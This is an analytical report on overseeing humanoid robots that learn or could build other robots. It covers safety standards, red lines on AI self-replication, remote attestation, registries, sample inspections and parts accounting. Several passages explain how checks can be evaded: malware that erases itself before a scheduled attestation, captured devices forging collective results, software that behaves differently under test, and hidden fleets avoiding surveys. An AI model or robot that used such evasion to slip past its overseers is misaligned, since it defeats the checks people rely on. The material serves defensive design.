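A law usually states the result a machine must achieve, and technical standards describe how to achieve and test it. In the EU, a product that follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Without such a standard, the manufacturer must show that the product meets those requirements.

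Walking robots do not yet have a main standard of their own. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) started work on ISO 25785-1 to fill a gap in the existing standards. The standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial settings. A European version of ISO 25785-1 has been in preparation since January 2026, according to *prEN ISO 25785-1*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. This version will exclude underground and nuclear sites, as well as dangerous loads such as molten metal.

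In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* summarised a guide that had examined five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots. ISO had published none of them, although a revised standard for service robots was in its final approval stage. According to the guide, the applicable rules depend on what a robot does, not what it looks like. A humanoid on a production line and the same model in a hotel may need to meet different standards. A robot that downloads a new skill could therefore fall under a different standard without any change to its body.

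The published scope of ISO 25785-1 covers the safety of robots that balance themselves and does not mention updates after sale. According to The Robot Report, a study group at the engineering association IEEE has proposed further standards, including ones for classifying humanoids and measuring their stability. These would provide better fall tests for approving updates, but would not determine when a modified robot must be tested.

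China has the broadest programme of humanoid standards. In August 2026 its industry ministry published a draft guideline that calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028 and for more than 200 companies to promote and apply them. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the standards would cover testing, key technologies, applications and safety, and would set a common format for robots' identity numbers. The public could comment on the draft until 23 September.

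Yin Chengxin, an official of the ministry's humanoid standards committee, told Yang (2026) that the safety framework will cover robots from development and training through operation and maintenance to retirement. This includes the period after sale, which the published scope of ISO 25785-1 does not mention. The committee has begun research on several mandatory standards and plans to write "red-line" standards for the main risks. The programme has not yet published a rule for updates that a robot starts itself.

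Drafting of separate international guidelines for industrial robots with AI began in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Their topics will include autonomous planning and cooperation between several machines, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026). A rule about robots that build robots would fit under either topic, but the organisers have not announced one.

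### Declared red lines

Scientists have proposed stricter limits than legislators have. In March 2024, researchers from China and Western countries, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their statement proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This limit would also apply to an AI system creating new ones with similar or greater abilities.

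This red line applies to some robots through their software. It would cover a humanoid that loaded its own AI model onto an empty body or took over another robot, but it would not clearly cover one that assembled a body and left it without software or installed a much weaker program. A fleet could therefore double its number of bodies and not cross the line until a person or machine loaded the model onto the new ones.

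The statement's wording on self-modification is stricter than most of the controls described so far because it requires human assistance as well as approval. A robot that retrained itself overnight with signed permission but no human help would violate it. It is debatable whether an approved change plan counts as explicit approval for every update within it. Applied strictly, the statement would prohibit even a robot's automatic correction for a worn knee joint, if that counts as the AI improving itself.

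The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, during the high-level week of the UN General Assembly. Its more than 200 prominent signatories, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, asked governments to agree on international red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The call leaves the choice of red lines to governments, but its supporting material suggests several, including a ban on AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Like the Beijing statement, the call is not binding, and neither text addresses the manufacture of robot bodies.

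A government could close that gap by defining replication as producing another working robot by any means, and by requiring authorisation that the robots do not control.

### Cost and delay

Manufacturers object that binding rules would be expensive and quickly become outdated. Peggy Johnson, chief executive of Agility Robotics, has asked American policymakers to prefer voluntary, industry-led standards, Le Fil Robotique reports. Yin said that traditional industries upgrade their technology over years, whereas humanoids change monthly and sometimes weekly. A standard that takes three years to write could be out of date by the time it is published.

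The EU has accepted part of this argument. It postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules because delays in finishing standards and appointing national authorities could significantly increase costs. But that is a reason to finish the standards sooner, since without them companies have to pay to work out for themselves what compliance means. Johnson's company would also benefit from rules its own industry wrote.

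If every update needed a new assessment, the delays could be dangerous as well as expensive, because a robot with a known security flaw might go months without a repair. Rules for learning robots should therefore allow urgent fixes to be installed quickly and reviewed in full afterwards.

Change plans remove much of the objection to the cost of outside assessment. Suppose an assessment costs €100,000 and takes two months, and a manufacturer releases an update every month. Assessing all twelve updates separately would cost €1.2 million a year, and each would reach customers two months late. If a change plan covering ten of them cost €200,000 to assess, the total would fall to €400,000, including separate assessments for the other two, and the ten could be released as soon as they passed their tests. A small company would still find this harder to afford than a large one, so regulators might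 reduce their fees for small firms or publish model plans for common tasks.

The saving comes from letting the manufacturer run most of the tests. An inspector who visits a year later will find a log of approved versions and test results that the company and its robots mostly produced. The inspector needs a way to confirm that a robot is running the version in its log.

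## Checking what each robot is running

A robot's own log is weak evidence of what it is running, because an intruder who can change the software can often change the log too. *Remote attestation* is harder to fake. The robot's root of trust signs a report on the software the robot has loaded, and a remote computer checks the report. The technique is borrowed from laptops, phones and network equipment.

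### One check, step by step

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues wrote *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334) for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical rules. The document gives the parties standard names. The robot is the *attester*. A *verifier* judges its report, and a *relying party* acts on the verdict, for example by renewing the robot's permission lease. An *endorser* vouches for the root of trust, and a *reference value provider* supplies the fingerprints of approved software. The manufacturer usually fills the last two roles.

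The check begins during secure boot. Each program calculates the next one's *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash goes into a protected register, which nobody can simply overwrite. As Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ESAU*, explain, software can only extend the register:

new value = H(old value ‖ new hash)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Nobody can run H backwards, so malware that loads later cannot erase the record that it loaded.

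The verifier then sends the robot a *nonce*, a fresh random number, and the root of trust signs it together with the register values. The nonce stops an intruder from resending a report saved before the robot was compromised. The signature stops anyone from editing the report on the way. Because each robot has a different key, the signature also stops an infected robot from passing off a healthy robot's report as its own.

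Next, the verifier checks the endorser's certificate for the robot's key. This check detects a laptop imitating a robot with a key it generated itself. Birkholz and colleagues warn that such a certificate may cover every device a manufacturer makes. An owner who wants to admit only particular robots therefore needs a list of their individual keys.

Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with the approved values. An unknown hash means someone has altered the software, and an old one may mean someone has reinstalled a genuine version with a known flaw. A hospital robot with current software would get its lease renewed. One a version behind might be allowed to finish its deliveries but not to install new skills, and one with unknown software would get no renewal. The verifier signs each verdict and gives it an expiry time, so the robot cannot alter it or use it indefinitely.

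A robot can carry its verdict and show it to several relying parties, an arrangement that RFC 9334 compares to a passport. This is useful in a building with a poor connection, but a verdict valid for a day may be almost a day out of date.

The check takes little time on small robots. In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets*, Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026) fitted a wheeled TurtleBot3 with a security chip and found that attestation added 314 milliseconds to its start-up time. The check is meant to keep cloned and unregistered robots out of the fleet. The attacks in their experiments all targeted the network, so they don't show how hard attestation is to defeat.

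### From one robot to a million devices

If 10,000 humanoids each report once an hour, the verifier receives about three reports a second, which an ordinary server can handle. The verifier can therefore check every robot individually if the fleet has good internet connections. Collective methods are more useful where devices can reach only their neighbours, as in a mine, or have very little computing power.

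Asokan, Brasser and colleagues published the first collective method, *SEDA*, in 2015. The verifier sends a request to one device, which passes it to its neighbours, and they pass it to theirs, forming a tree. Each device compares its neighbours' software with the certified versions it learned when they joined. It counts how many devices below it answered and how many passed, and sends both totals up the tree. The first device signs the final totals and a report on itself. In a group of 10,000, the verifier accepts the result only if both totals are 9,999.

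At the speeds reported for a 24-megahertz prototype processor, an ordinary device with 12 neighbours takes about 49 milliseconds for this work. The first device takes about 400 milliseconds, mostly for its signature. In simulations described in the longer technical report, *SEDA Scalable Embedded Device Attestation*, a million devices arranged in a tree finished in less than 1.6 seconds because the branches work in parallel. In a single chain of a million devices, the assumed delay of 20 milliseconds per link would alone add up to about 11 hours for the request and reply.

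These times exclude the time each device takes to hash its own software. A humanoid that hashes one gigabyte per second would need 14 seconds for a 14-gigabyte model, far longer than the rest of the check. It would probably hash the model at start-up and report the stored result afterwards.

The literature review *Remote Attestation* (2021) points out that collective totals also don't show which device failed. SEDA can add the names of failed devices to the report, but this makes the messages longer.

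A worse problem is that SEDA assumes nobody tampers with the hardware. Asokan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who extracts one device's keys can forge results for it and every device below it. In a binary tree of 10,000 robots, an attacker who captured a robot just below the top could forge results for almost 5,000 others. Having both the parent and the grandparent check each device prevents this, unless the attacker captures two neighbours. With individual reports, an attacker who captures one robot can forge only that robot's report, which is a good reason to use them wherever there is a connection.

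### Robots that move, disconnect or disappear

The basic version of SEDA needs the connections between devices to stay the same during a check, but walking robots may change them by moving. According to *PADS* (2018), several later methods had a similar weakness, because they needed every device to stay connected throughout. Devices can instead measure themselves on a schedule and store the results until a verifier collects them, as in *ERASMUS* (2017). A robot in a mine that connects once a week would then deliver 168 hourly measurements. A protected counter should number them, so that a deleted measurement leaves a gap in the sequence.

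Drones can also share results directly. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a method in which each drone passes on its own result and combines the results it receives from the others. This method doesn't need a fixed tree, but the combined result may take time to reach every drone.

Physical capture requires a different check, because an attacker who wants to open a device and extract its keys usually has to take it away for a while. Hsu and colleagues summarise a method called DARPA, in which devices send their neighbours regular *heartbeat* messages. If a device stops sending them for too long, a neighbour reports it to the verifier.

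Humanoids also stop reporting for harmless reasons, such as repairs, transport and flat batteries. If each of 10,000 robots were off for a few hours once a month, the fleet would produce about 333 alarms a day. Owners could reduce the number by announcing planned absences, but a thief inside the company could announce one to hide a theft. A robot that returns from a long unexplained absence should have its housing and security chip inspected before it gets a new lease.

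### Weights that have no approved fingerprint

Hashes work well when thousands of robots run the same file, but badly when a robot learns. Changing one weight out of 7 billion produces a completely different hash, and the new hash doesn't show whether the change came from an hour of harmless training or from sabotage. If 10,000 robots trained every night, they would produce 3.65 million new files a year, none of which would match the manufacturer's list.

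When an update passes the update gate, the verifier can add the new hash to that robot's own list. The hardest changes to check are those the robot makes between visits to the gate, such as small corrections to its grip during a shift.

A workable substitute is to attest the parts that should stay fixed, together with the limits on the parts that may change. The root of trust would report four things:

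- the hash of the signed base model
- the hash of the protected core
- the size of any added module and the limits on its effect
- the latest value of a tamper-evident log of approved updates

This combination is a suggested design, not an established method for humanoids, though most of its parts exist. For example, RFC 9334 allows a verifier to accept any value within a range. A rule might limit an added module to 140 megabytes and let it change any joint command by at most 5 percent. The protected core would have to enforce the second limit while the robot moves, because measuring a file can't guarantee what the file will do.

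The log can use the same trick as the start-up register. Each value depends on the one before it:

L(n) = H(L(n−1) ‖ entry n)

Each log entry contains the hash of the new module, the gate's signature and the time. The robot sends the entries, and the verifier recalculates the hash chain from them and compares the final result with the value signed by the root of trust. If someone deletes entry 212 from a log of 365, every later value in the chain changes and the comparison fails. A counter that can only go up stops an intruder from restoring last month's software together with last month's log.

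The log must also cover the robot's stored notes, because the coding agent described earlier became much less safe through its notes alone. But a robot writes notes all day, so sending each one to the gate would be impractical. The core could instead limit what notes can affect, for instance by never letting them override a stop or a speed limit.

Two other techniques help to establish where a model came from. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording how developers build AI models, suggests keeping special fingerprints that could connect a fine-tuned model to its ancestor when ordinary hashes fail. *AttestLLM* (2025) is designed to protect hardware companies' property by letting only authorised models run on their devices. It hides a device-specific *watermark*, a pattern that only the right decoder can find, in a language model's weights, and it recovered the watermark in every test. However,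 a watermark that survives changes to the weights could also survive harmful training, so detecting it would not rule out such training.

### How long a change can go unnoticed

Suppose the verifier checks a robot every T hours, and someone makes a lasting change at a random moment. The verifier finds the change after T/2 hours on average and after T hours at most. With daily checks, the average is 12 hours.

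A change that someone undoes before the next check can go undetected. If checks happen every T hours and the change lasts d hours, where d is less than T, the chance that a check falls within that period is d/T. For a two-hour change and daily checks, the chance is about 8 percent. An intruder who knows that the check always happens at 3 a.m. can reduce that chance to zero. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (Frolikov, Prapty and Kim, 2025) describes malware that infects a device, does its work, then erases itself and restores the original software.

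Random timing removes the predictable safe period. If checks come at completely random moments, averaging one a day, the chance of catching a single two-hour change is 1 − e^(−2/24), still about 8 percent. But an intruder who makes a two-hour change every day for a month has a 92 percent chance of being caught at least once.

However, a lasting change now takes 24 hours to find on average, twice as long as with regular checks, because some gaps are much longer than a day and a change is more likely to fall into a long gap than a short one. One check at a random time in each calendar day would bring the average down to 14 hours, but an intruder who notices the day's check then knows there won't be another before midnight. A mixture of regular and random checks avoids both problems but requires more checks.

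The robot's main software must also have no chance to hide evidence of tampering when an attestation request arrives. In TRAIN, a system by Frolikov and colleagues, a small trusted program controls the network connection and handles these requests before anything else. In *SeED* (Ibrahim, Sadeghi and Zeitouni, 2017), the device starts its own checks, so nobody can exhaust it with a flood of fake requests. A humanoid that did this would need a timer that its main software could neither read nor stop.

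Keeping a continuous log helps more than timing the checks better. One version of TRAIN uses hardware that records when the device's program memory last changed, and stores the time where no software can alter it. If malware restores the original program before the next check, the recorded time still shows that the program was changed. The record is only 32 bytes, so the device does not have to hash its whole memory again. TRAIN is designed for chips with at most about 64 kilobytes of memory, and a humanoid's much larger storage would need its own version of the hardware. Even then, the record would miss an attack that misuses approved code in working memory without changing the stored program.

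If the verifier works through a fleet over an hour, malware could also escape detection by moving from robots still waiting for their check to robots that have already passed. TRAIN has all devices measure themselves at almost the same moment, using clocks that cost less than 60 cents each. The devices can send their results later, so the verifier doesn't have to receive 10,000 reports at once.

Malware might also block the checks. RFC 9334 describes a protected timer that restarts a device if the timer stops receiving fresh results from the checks. A walking humanoid should kneel or sit before such a restart because it could otherwise fall.

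### What a clean report leaves out

A robot can pass every check and still be dangerous, because attestation identifies its software without testing whether that software is safe. Qin and colleagues cite a benchmark in which even the most cautious of the tested robot agents refused only 10 percent of hazardous tasks. If a manufacturer had approved that agent, a robot running it would still pass attestation.

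Attestation also provides little information about the robot's body. RFC 9334 describes routers whose main unit collects reports from the other units, and a humanoid's computer could do the same for its drive boards and cameras. The verifier could then confirm that each board was genuine and ran approved firmware, but it would not detect that someone had put tape over a camera, bent a forearm or fitted a longer gripper.

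The hardest case is a dishonest manufacturer. It writes the software, supplies the list of approved hashes and vouches for the security chips, so it can put a hidden command into an official release and every robot running that release will pass the check. The check is also unreliable if the manufacturer's factory has leaked its keys. An independent laboratory could reduce the risk by examining the source code, compiling it and confirming that the result matches the published hash. This works only if the manufacturer hands over the code and compiling it gives exactly the same result every time. It is less useful for a learned policy, because nobody can read the policy's weights the way they can read source code.

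The verifier also needs oversight. Hsu and colleagues designed ESAU because administrators of a cloud service could misuse what they learn about the devices they manage. ESAU's cloud service helps with the checks but cannot gain access to a device without the owner's authorisation. This protects honest owners from the service, but it would work poorly against an owner who had altered the robots, so an outside authority would still need to receive the results of the checks.

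### Inspections, behavioural tests and event recorders

An inspector with the robot's build record can compare part numbers, check seals, measure the reach of the arms and look for added radios or covered sensors. If this takes an hour per robot, inspecting a fleet of 10,000 once a year would take about six full-time inspectors. Inspecting only a sample would reduce the work.

Behavioural tests can reveal problems that hashes and inspections miss. A tester might push the robot, step into its path or ask it to do something it should refuse, then compare its response with the certified baseline. Some tests should be unannounced and take place during ordinary work, because software that behaves differently under test conditions could pass a scheduled test. Behavioural tests still cover only a small fraction of the situations a robot will meet.

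Robots could also watch one another. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026), robots vote to expel members that behave suspiciously. In one experiment, a group of 12 received a stream of newcomers, each with a 50 percent chance of being malicious. When newcomers gained voting power slowly, the number of malicious robots fell almost to zero, even when they were harder to detect. But the robots also expelled many honest members, because the rule for spotting collusion could flag honest robots that agreed with each other. It would be reasonable for a hospital to inspect a robot after such a vote, but not to switch it off automatically.

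*Event recorders* add to the software version given by attestation by showing what the robot sensed and did before something went wrong. Recording three values for each of 40 joints, 500 times a second at four bytes per value, takes 240 kilobytes a second, or about 21 gigabytes a day. A cheap memory card can hold several days of that. Four cameras at 5 megabits a second each would add 216 gigabytes a day, so a recorder might keep only the last few minutes of video and save them permanently after a fall, a collision or an emergency stop. The recorder should be separate from the main computer, because otherwise an intruder who got into that computer could rewrite the record of an accident.

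China has begun to develop such a device. On 16 June 2026, a national humanoid robot innovation centre in Shanghai announced a "black box" security key for robots, along with an electronic fence and an identity code for each machine (陈, 2026, *“一机一码”赋予每台机器人专属身份证*). The announcement explains the identity code but not what the black box would record.

### The privacy cost

An hourly check produces 8,760 reports a year from each home. Even without video, their timing could show when the household gets up, leaves and goes on holiday. The list of installed skills could reveal that someone needs help with washing or medication. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attestation can expose information about a device's users and help attackers find devices with vulnerable software.

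The objection is strong because owners cannot easily opt out. If a robot needs a clean report to renew its lease, an owner who refuses to report loses the robot. Attestation can also be used against the owner. RFC 9334 lists protecting a manufacturer's AI model as one use, and the people it is protected from might include the customer. A company could use the same check to lock out independent repairers or software it dislikes.

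Sending less information would remove part of the problem. The report needs hashes, counters and log values, but no images, maps or conversations, and the verifier could delete successful reports after a few days. A cryptographic method called *direct anonymous attestation* goes further by letting a robot prove that it belongs to a large approved group without revealing which member it is. But the authority can then no longer easily tell which home has a faulty robot, or notice that many robots are using the same stolen key.

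A home robot could instead report to a small verifier in the house, which would send the authority a signed pass or fail once a day. The authority would also have to attest the verifier, since the owner could tamper with it. But the authority would receive 365 short messages a year instead of 8,760 detailed reports. Hourly reports are easier to justify for robots on a production line, because these robots can help build other robots and aren't in anyone's home.

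## Counting a fleet and finding unregistered robots

A verifier can only check robots it knows about. If all 10,000 robots on its list return clean reports, those robots are running approved software, but the reports would look the same if another 50 unlisted robots were working in a nearby warehouse. No number of checks on registered robots can show that there are no unregistered ones.

Inspections of declared items can miss undeclared ones, as nuclear inspectors found in Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, regularly inspected the material that Iraq declared in the 1980s and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, some of it at a research centre they had been visiting for years. The IAEA now checks whether a country's declaration is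 complete as well as correct. In 1997 its board approved a stronger type of agreement, the Additional Protocol, to help inspectors look for undeclared sites.

For robots, the declaration would be a *registry*, the authoritative list of robots allowed to exist and operate, with their identities and approved configurations.

### China's identity platform

China has the closest thing to a working registry. On 22 May 2026 a standards committee of its industry ministry launched a platform meant to follow each humanoid from development to recycling (陈, 2026, *2.8万台机器人有“身份证号”了!*). Each robot gets a 29-character code, with two characters for the country of origin, four for the manufacturer, six for the model and 17 for the individual robot. The committee designed the code to accommodate the numbering that leading makers already used. Dong Jian of the China Electronics Standardization Institute said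 compatibility and consensus had been harder to achieve than the technology.

Under the accompanying standard, a robot may not leave the factory without a code, and every humanoid sold or used in China needs an entry in the platform's database. A repairer who replaces a key part needs authorisation and must re-bind the code and retest the robot, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of 9 June. Before a robot is recycled, its data must be wiped and everything linked to its identity cancelled. Scrapped robots may not be refurbished and resold. The repair and scrapping rules matter most for finding unregistered robots, because old robots are an obvious source of parts for new ones.

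When the platform opened, it had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots of over 200 models from more than 100 companies. *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* (IT之家, 2026) still gave May's figure in November, although several factories had opened or expanded since. The 28,000 were probably a large share of all humanoids in existence, since companies worldwide had made or delivered only about 35,000 in the 18 months to June 2026. Nobody can work out the exact share, because the totals cover different periods and may be based on different definitions of a humanoid.

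Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) describes a strict rule of "no code, no market access", but the rule has less legal force than this suggests. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) notes that China has so far issued only a group standard, a type published by industry associations, and that officials are still developing mandatory standards. It also describes people scanning a robot's identity card in the street with a phone, but Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) says the cards were expected later.

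### The draft rules of November 2026

In November the ministry proposed firmer rules that would cover all robots, including industrial arms. The public could comment until 5 December. *工信部发文，事关机器人* (中财网, 2026) summarises the proposal. A manufacturer would apply for codes and put one on each robot before it left the factory, in digital, human-readable and machine-readable form. It would then have 20 working days to report which codes it had used. A plant making one robot every ten minutes for eight hours a day could make 960 in that time, so the registry would always lag behind production.

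The draft also sets something like a build quota. In one year, a company should generally not apply for codes equal to more than 300 percent of its actual output the year before. Industry output has been doubling every six months, and a company growing at that pace would quadruple its output in a year and reach the cap. It could then get more codes by sending evidence of its production. The cap therefore seems meant to stop companies from hoarding codes, and would do little to limit how many robots China builds.

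Even so, a company that made 10,000 robots last year and makes 12,000 this year could hold 18,000 codes that belong to no robot. The platform would cancel any codes the company had not reported using by 31 January of the following year, but until then someone inside the company could give one to an unapproved robot.

### Built to settle blame

Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the committee, explained the need for the platform with the example of an accident in which nobody can tell whether the user or the product was at fault. Yu Xiuming of the standards institute also wants the codes to help Chinese companies export, through mutual recognition with other countries. The platform's designers were not thinking about robots that copy themselves. A registry built for their purposes has to identify a robot that has hurt someone, but it doesn't have to prove that every robot is on the list.

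Under the November draft, manufacturers would be responsible for the accuracy and completeness of their own entries and would have to keep supporting documents. An auditor could examine those documents, but the published summaries mention no outside audit or independent count. The committee that set up the platform also has close ties to the industry. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) names a ministry official as chairman, and the founder of Unitree and a representative of its rival AgiBot among the deputy chairmen. Manufacturers' knowledge is valuable for writing a standard, but whoever audits their production figures should be independent of them.

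### What a registry entry needs

Anyone can copy a printed code, so a registry entry should include the public key that matches the secret key in the robot's root of trust. It should also list the robot's owner, site and approved configuration, the serial numbers of its controlled parts, and whether it is in use, under repair, exported or scrapped. Each change should add a dated line without erasing earlier ones. The plant would propose entries, the authority would confirm them, and the auditor could read the whole registry but not change it.

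Outdated entries are as much of a problem as missing ones. If owners scrap 500 robots a year without reporting it, after four years the registry will list 2,000 robots that no longer exist, and someone could give any of those identities to a hidden robot. The authority could suspend an entry if a year passes with neither a clean report nor a confirmation from the owner. It should remove a scrapped robot from the registry only after the robot's security chip and controlled parts have been returned.

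### Inspecting a sample

Attestation reveals little about a robot's body, so someone has to visit the robot, and visiting a random sample is cheaper than visiting everyone. Suppose r robots out of N have been altered and an inspector examines n of them. Each altered robot has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so the chance of missing all of them is approximately

P(miss) ≈ (1 − n/N)^r

For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, P(miss) must be 0.05, which gives

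n ≈ N × (1 − 0.05^(1/r))

If 30 of 10,000 robots are altered, the sample size n is about 950. If only one is altered, n is 9,500. At an hour per robot, one person would need about seven months to inspect 950 robots and almost six years to inspect 9,500. IAEA inspectors plan their samples with essentially the same formula.

A clean sample of 950 is therefore good evidence that fewer than about 30 robots are altered, but not that none are. That may be enough for a fault such as worn foot pads, but not if a single altered robot could start building others. Even if the owner inspected a new random sample every month, one altered robot would have a 30 percent chance of being missed in all twelve inspections in a year.

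The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every altered robot they examine. If the inspector notices only 80 percent of alterations, the sample needed when 30 robots are altered rises to about 1,190. If only one robot is altered, even examining all 10,000 would find it only 80 percent of the time. The inspector, not the owner, must choose the sample. An owner who can excuse a few robots as "away for repair" may use this to hide the altered ones, so the inspector should insist on seeing the excused robots later.

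A sensible approach is to check every robot's software automatically, fully inspect every robot in the riskiest jobs, and inspect the bodies of only a sample of the rest. If 200 of the 10,000 robots help build humanoids, one inspector can examine them all in 200 hours.

### Balancing the parts

Finding unlisted robots requires records that the robots themselves do not produce. The most useful are records of parts. Suppose a manufacturer fits 28 actuators of a recorded type to each robot, and its suppliers report what they have shipped:

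| Entry | Actuators |
|---|---|
| Received from suppliers | 300,000 |
| In 10,000 registered robots | 280,000 |
| Used as spares | 5,000 |
| Counted in stock | 14,000 |
| Missing | 1,000 |

The 1,000 missing actuators could equip 35 robots, with 20 left over. The IAEA calls such a gap *material unaccounted for*, or MUF, and calculates it as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the stock at the beginning, X is what arrived, Y is what left and PE is the stock that someone physically counts at the end. Here that is (0 + 300,000 − 285,000) − 14,000.

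Checking a second type of part can greatly lower the estimate. If the same audit finds only two controlled computing modules missing, a builder could complete at most two robots with the missing parts, even with enough actuators for 35. The scarcest missing part sets the limit, as long as it has no substitute. If the builder can use an ordinary graphics card instead of the controlled module, the limit rises back to 35.

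Each of the 5,000 spares replaced a worn actuator, so 5,000 old actuators should have come back for scrap. If only 4,000 did, the other 1,000 are unaccounted for, and some may still work. An audit that tracked only new parts would miss them.

Inspectors should count the actuators on the shelves rather than rely on the plant's computer records, because whoever took the actuators may have altered them. If the company has several plants, inspectors should count the stock at all of them on the same day. Otherwise the company could hide a shortage at one plant by bringing in a few pallets from another. The IAEA also puts seals on stores and cameras inside them so that inspectors don't have to recount everything at each visit.

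### Counting errors and the nuclear example

A gap of 1,000 doesn't prove that anyone has stolen anything. Clerks enter deliveries twice, technicians forget to record repairs, and boxes contain 49 parts instead of 50. Suppose the typical error (the standard deviation) is 150 actuators in the delivery records, 200 in the repair records and 100 in the stock count. If these errors are independent, they combine to

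√(150² + 200² + 100²) ≈ 269

A gap of 1,000 is 3.7 times this, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller thefts are easier to hide. If inspectors investigate any gap above 443, honest accounts will trigger an investigation 5 percent of the time. The theft of 280 actuators, enough for ten robots, would trigger one only about 27 percent of the time. Inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 885 actuators, enough for 31 robots.

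Nuclear accountants have a harder version of this problem, because they often have to measure liquids and powders. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives an expected uncertainty of about 1 percent for plants that separate plutonium from used fuel. In a plant that separates eight tonnes a year, that is 80 kilograms. The agency treats eight kilograms as a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its plant at Tokai had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected over about 25 years. After further study, the Japanese authorities explained all but 59 kilograms of the difference. Nobody found evidence of theft, but the accounts alone could not have ruled it out.

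Robot parts are more like complete fuel assemblies, which IAEA inspectors count and identify by serial number. If each part has a serial number, an audit can identify the 1,000 missing actuators instead of only counting them, and finding one later in a repair shop can lead investigators to the rest. At Beijing's pilot plant for humanoids, every part already has a traceable "ID card", according to the Beijing Municipal Government. The plant keeps these records for its own use, so an outside auditor would have to compare them with the suppliers' records.

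The IAEA also bases its timetable on how quickly someone could misuse the material. It aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which would need much more work. By the same logic, a yearly count of actuators is too slow if someone could assemble them into robots in a week. Computing modules and finished joints might need a monthly balance, whereas a yearly one would be enough for unmachined gear blanks.

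A parts balance covers only recorded parts, so a group that builds robots from salvaged joints or unrecorded actuators creates no discrepancy in the accounts.

### Meeting robots in the field

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing what share of a later catch is marked. The same method, *capture-recapture*, can test how complete a robot registry is. Registered robots count as marked, and an independent survey serves as the later catch.

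Suppose surveyors visit randomly chosen sites and meet 500 humanoids, of which 490 are on a registry of 28,000. If the registry covers the same share of all robots as of the survey, the total is

N ≈ 28,000 × 500 / 490 ≈ 28,571

or about 571 unregistered robots. With only ten unregistered robots in the survey, chance matters a great deal, and the 95 percent range for the unregistered total runs from about 270 to 1,060.

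The result is also sensitive to small mistakes. If dirt or damage made 2 percent of the codes unreadable, a fully registered fleet would produce the same ten robots that appeared unregistered. Surveyors should therefore challenge each robot's key as well as read its label. If 2,000 of the registered robots no longer exist, the calculation should start from 26,000, giving a total of about 26,531.

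The most troublesome assumption is that registered and unregistered robots are equally likely to appear in the survey. Someone who has avoided the registry will probably avoid surveyors too. If unregistered robots are half as likely as registered ones to be seen, there are about 1,140 of them instead of 571. If another 1,000 robots never leave a locked building, surveyors see none of them and the estimate doesn't change. Capture-recapture can therefore reveal ordinary gaps in a registry, such as those left by imported robots or careless owners, but it can't rule out a hidden fleet.

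Inspecting randomly chosen addresses is more useful than surveying streets and shopping centres, because the sample can include buildings closed to the public. But inspectors need a right of entry, and most of the buildings they check will contain no robots.

### Electricity, traffic and orders

Hidden robots still need power, repairs and parts. At an average of 500 watts each, 1,000 robots would use half a megawatt, which a power company would notice in a supposedly empty warehouse. But 35 robots would use 17.5 kilowatts, about as much as 15 American homes, and that could easily pass as a workshop's normal use.

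A manufacturer could use network traffic to count the robots that contact its service for updates or keys, and to look for identities missing from the registry. This would not find robots that stay offline or run someone else's software.

Requests for repairs or spare parts can reveal unregistered robots, because even a hidden robot wears out. A repair shop might receive an actuator whose serial number belongs to a robot in another city. Sales records could also show an unusual combination, such as 280 actuators, 20 hands and ten processor boards going to a company with no robots on the registry. A careful buyer would split the order between several sellers. Banks face the same problem when customers split cash deposits to stay below a reporting threshold, and they deal with it by adding up the deposits. Parts sellers could add up a buyer's orders in the same way only if they shared their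 records with a common authority.

All these signals produce false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 industrial sites have hidden robots, and a test flags 90 percent of those sites and 1 percent of the others. It will flag nine sites with hidden robots and about 100 without, so only about one flagged site in twelve has any. If inspectors search only the sites that a second, independent test of the same accuracy also flags, they will find robots at about eight sites, search about one site that has none, and miss about two sites with hidden robots.

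The tests would not be fully independent. A company that repairs factory arms buys actuators, uses a lot of electricity and receives worn joints from other cities, so it could trigger every test while doing nothing wrong. Investigators should first call and request records, and search only the sites whose operators can't explain the results. Otherwise, searches of the first few hundred innocent businesses might turn the whole industry against the registry.

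### Two robots with one identity

A hidden robot may also copy the identity of a registered one. Surveyors would then read a valid code and count the robot as registered, so clones make a capture-recapture estimate too low. For a similar risk in drones, China's industry ministry has drafted rules that forbid duplicate or false identity codes and require a drone maker that changes a code during a repair to report the change within seven working days.

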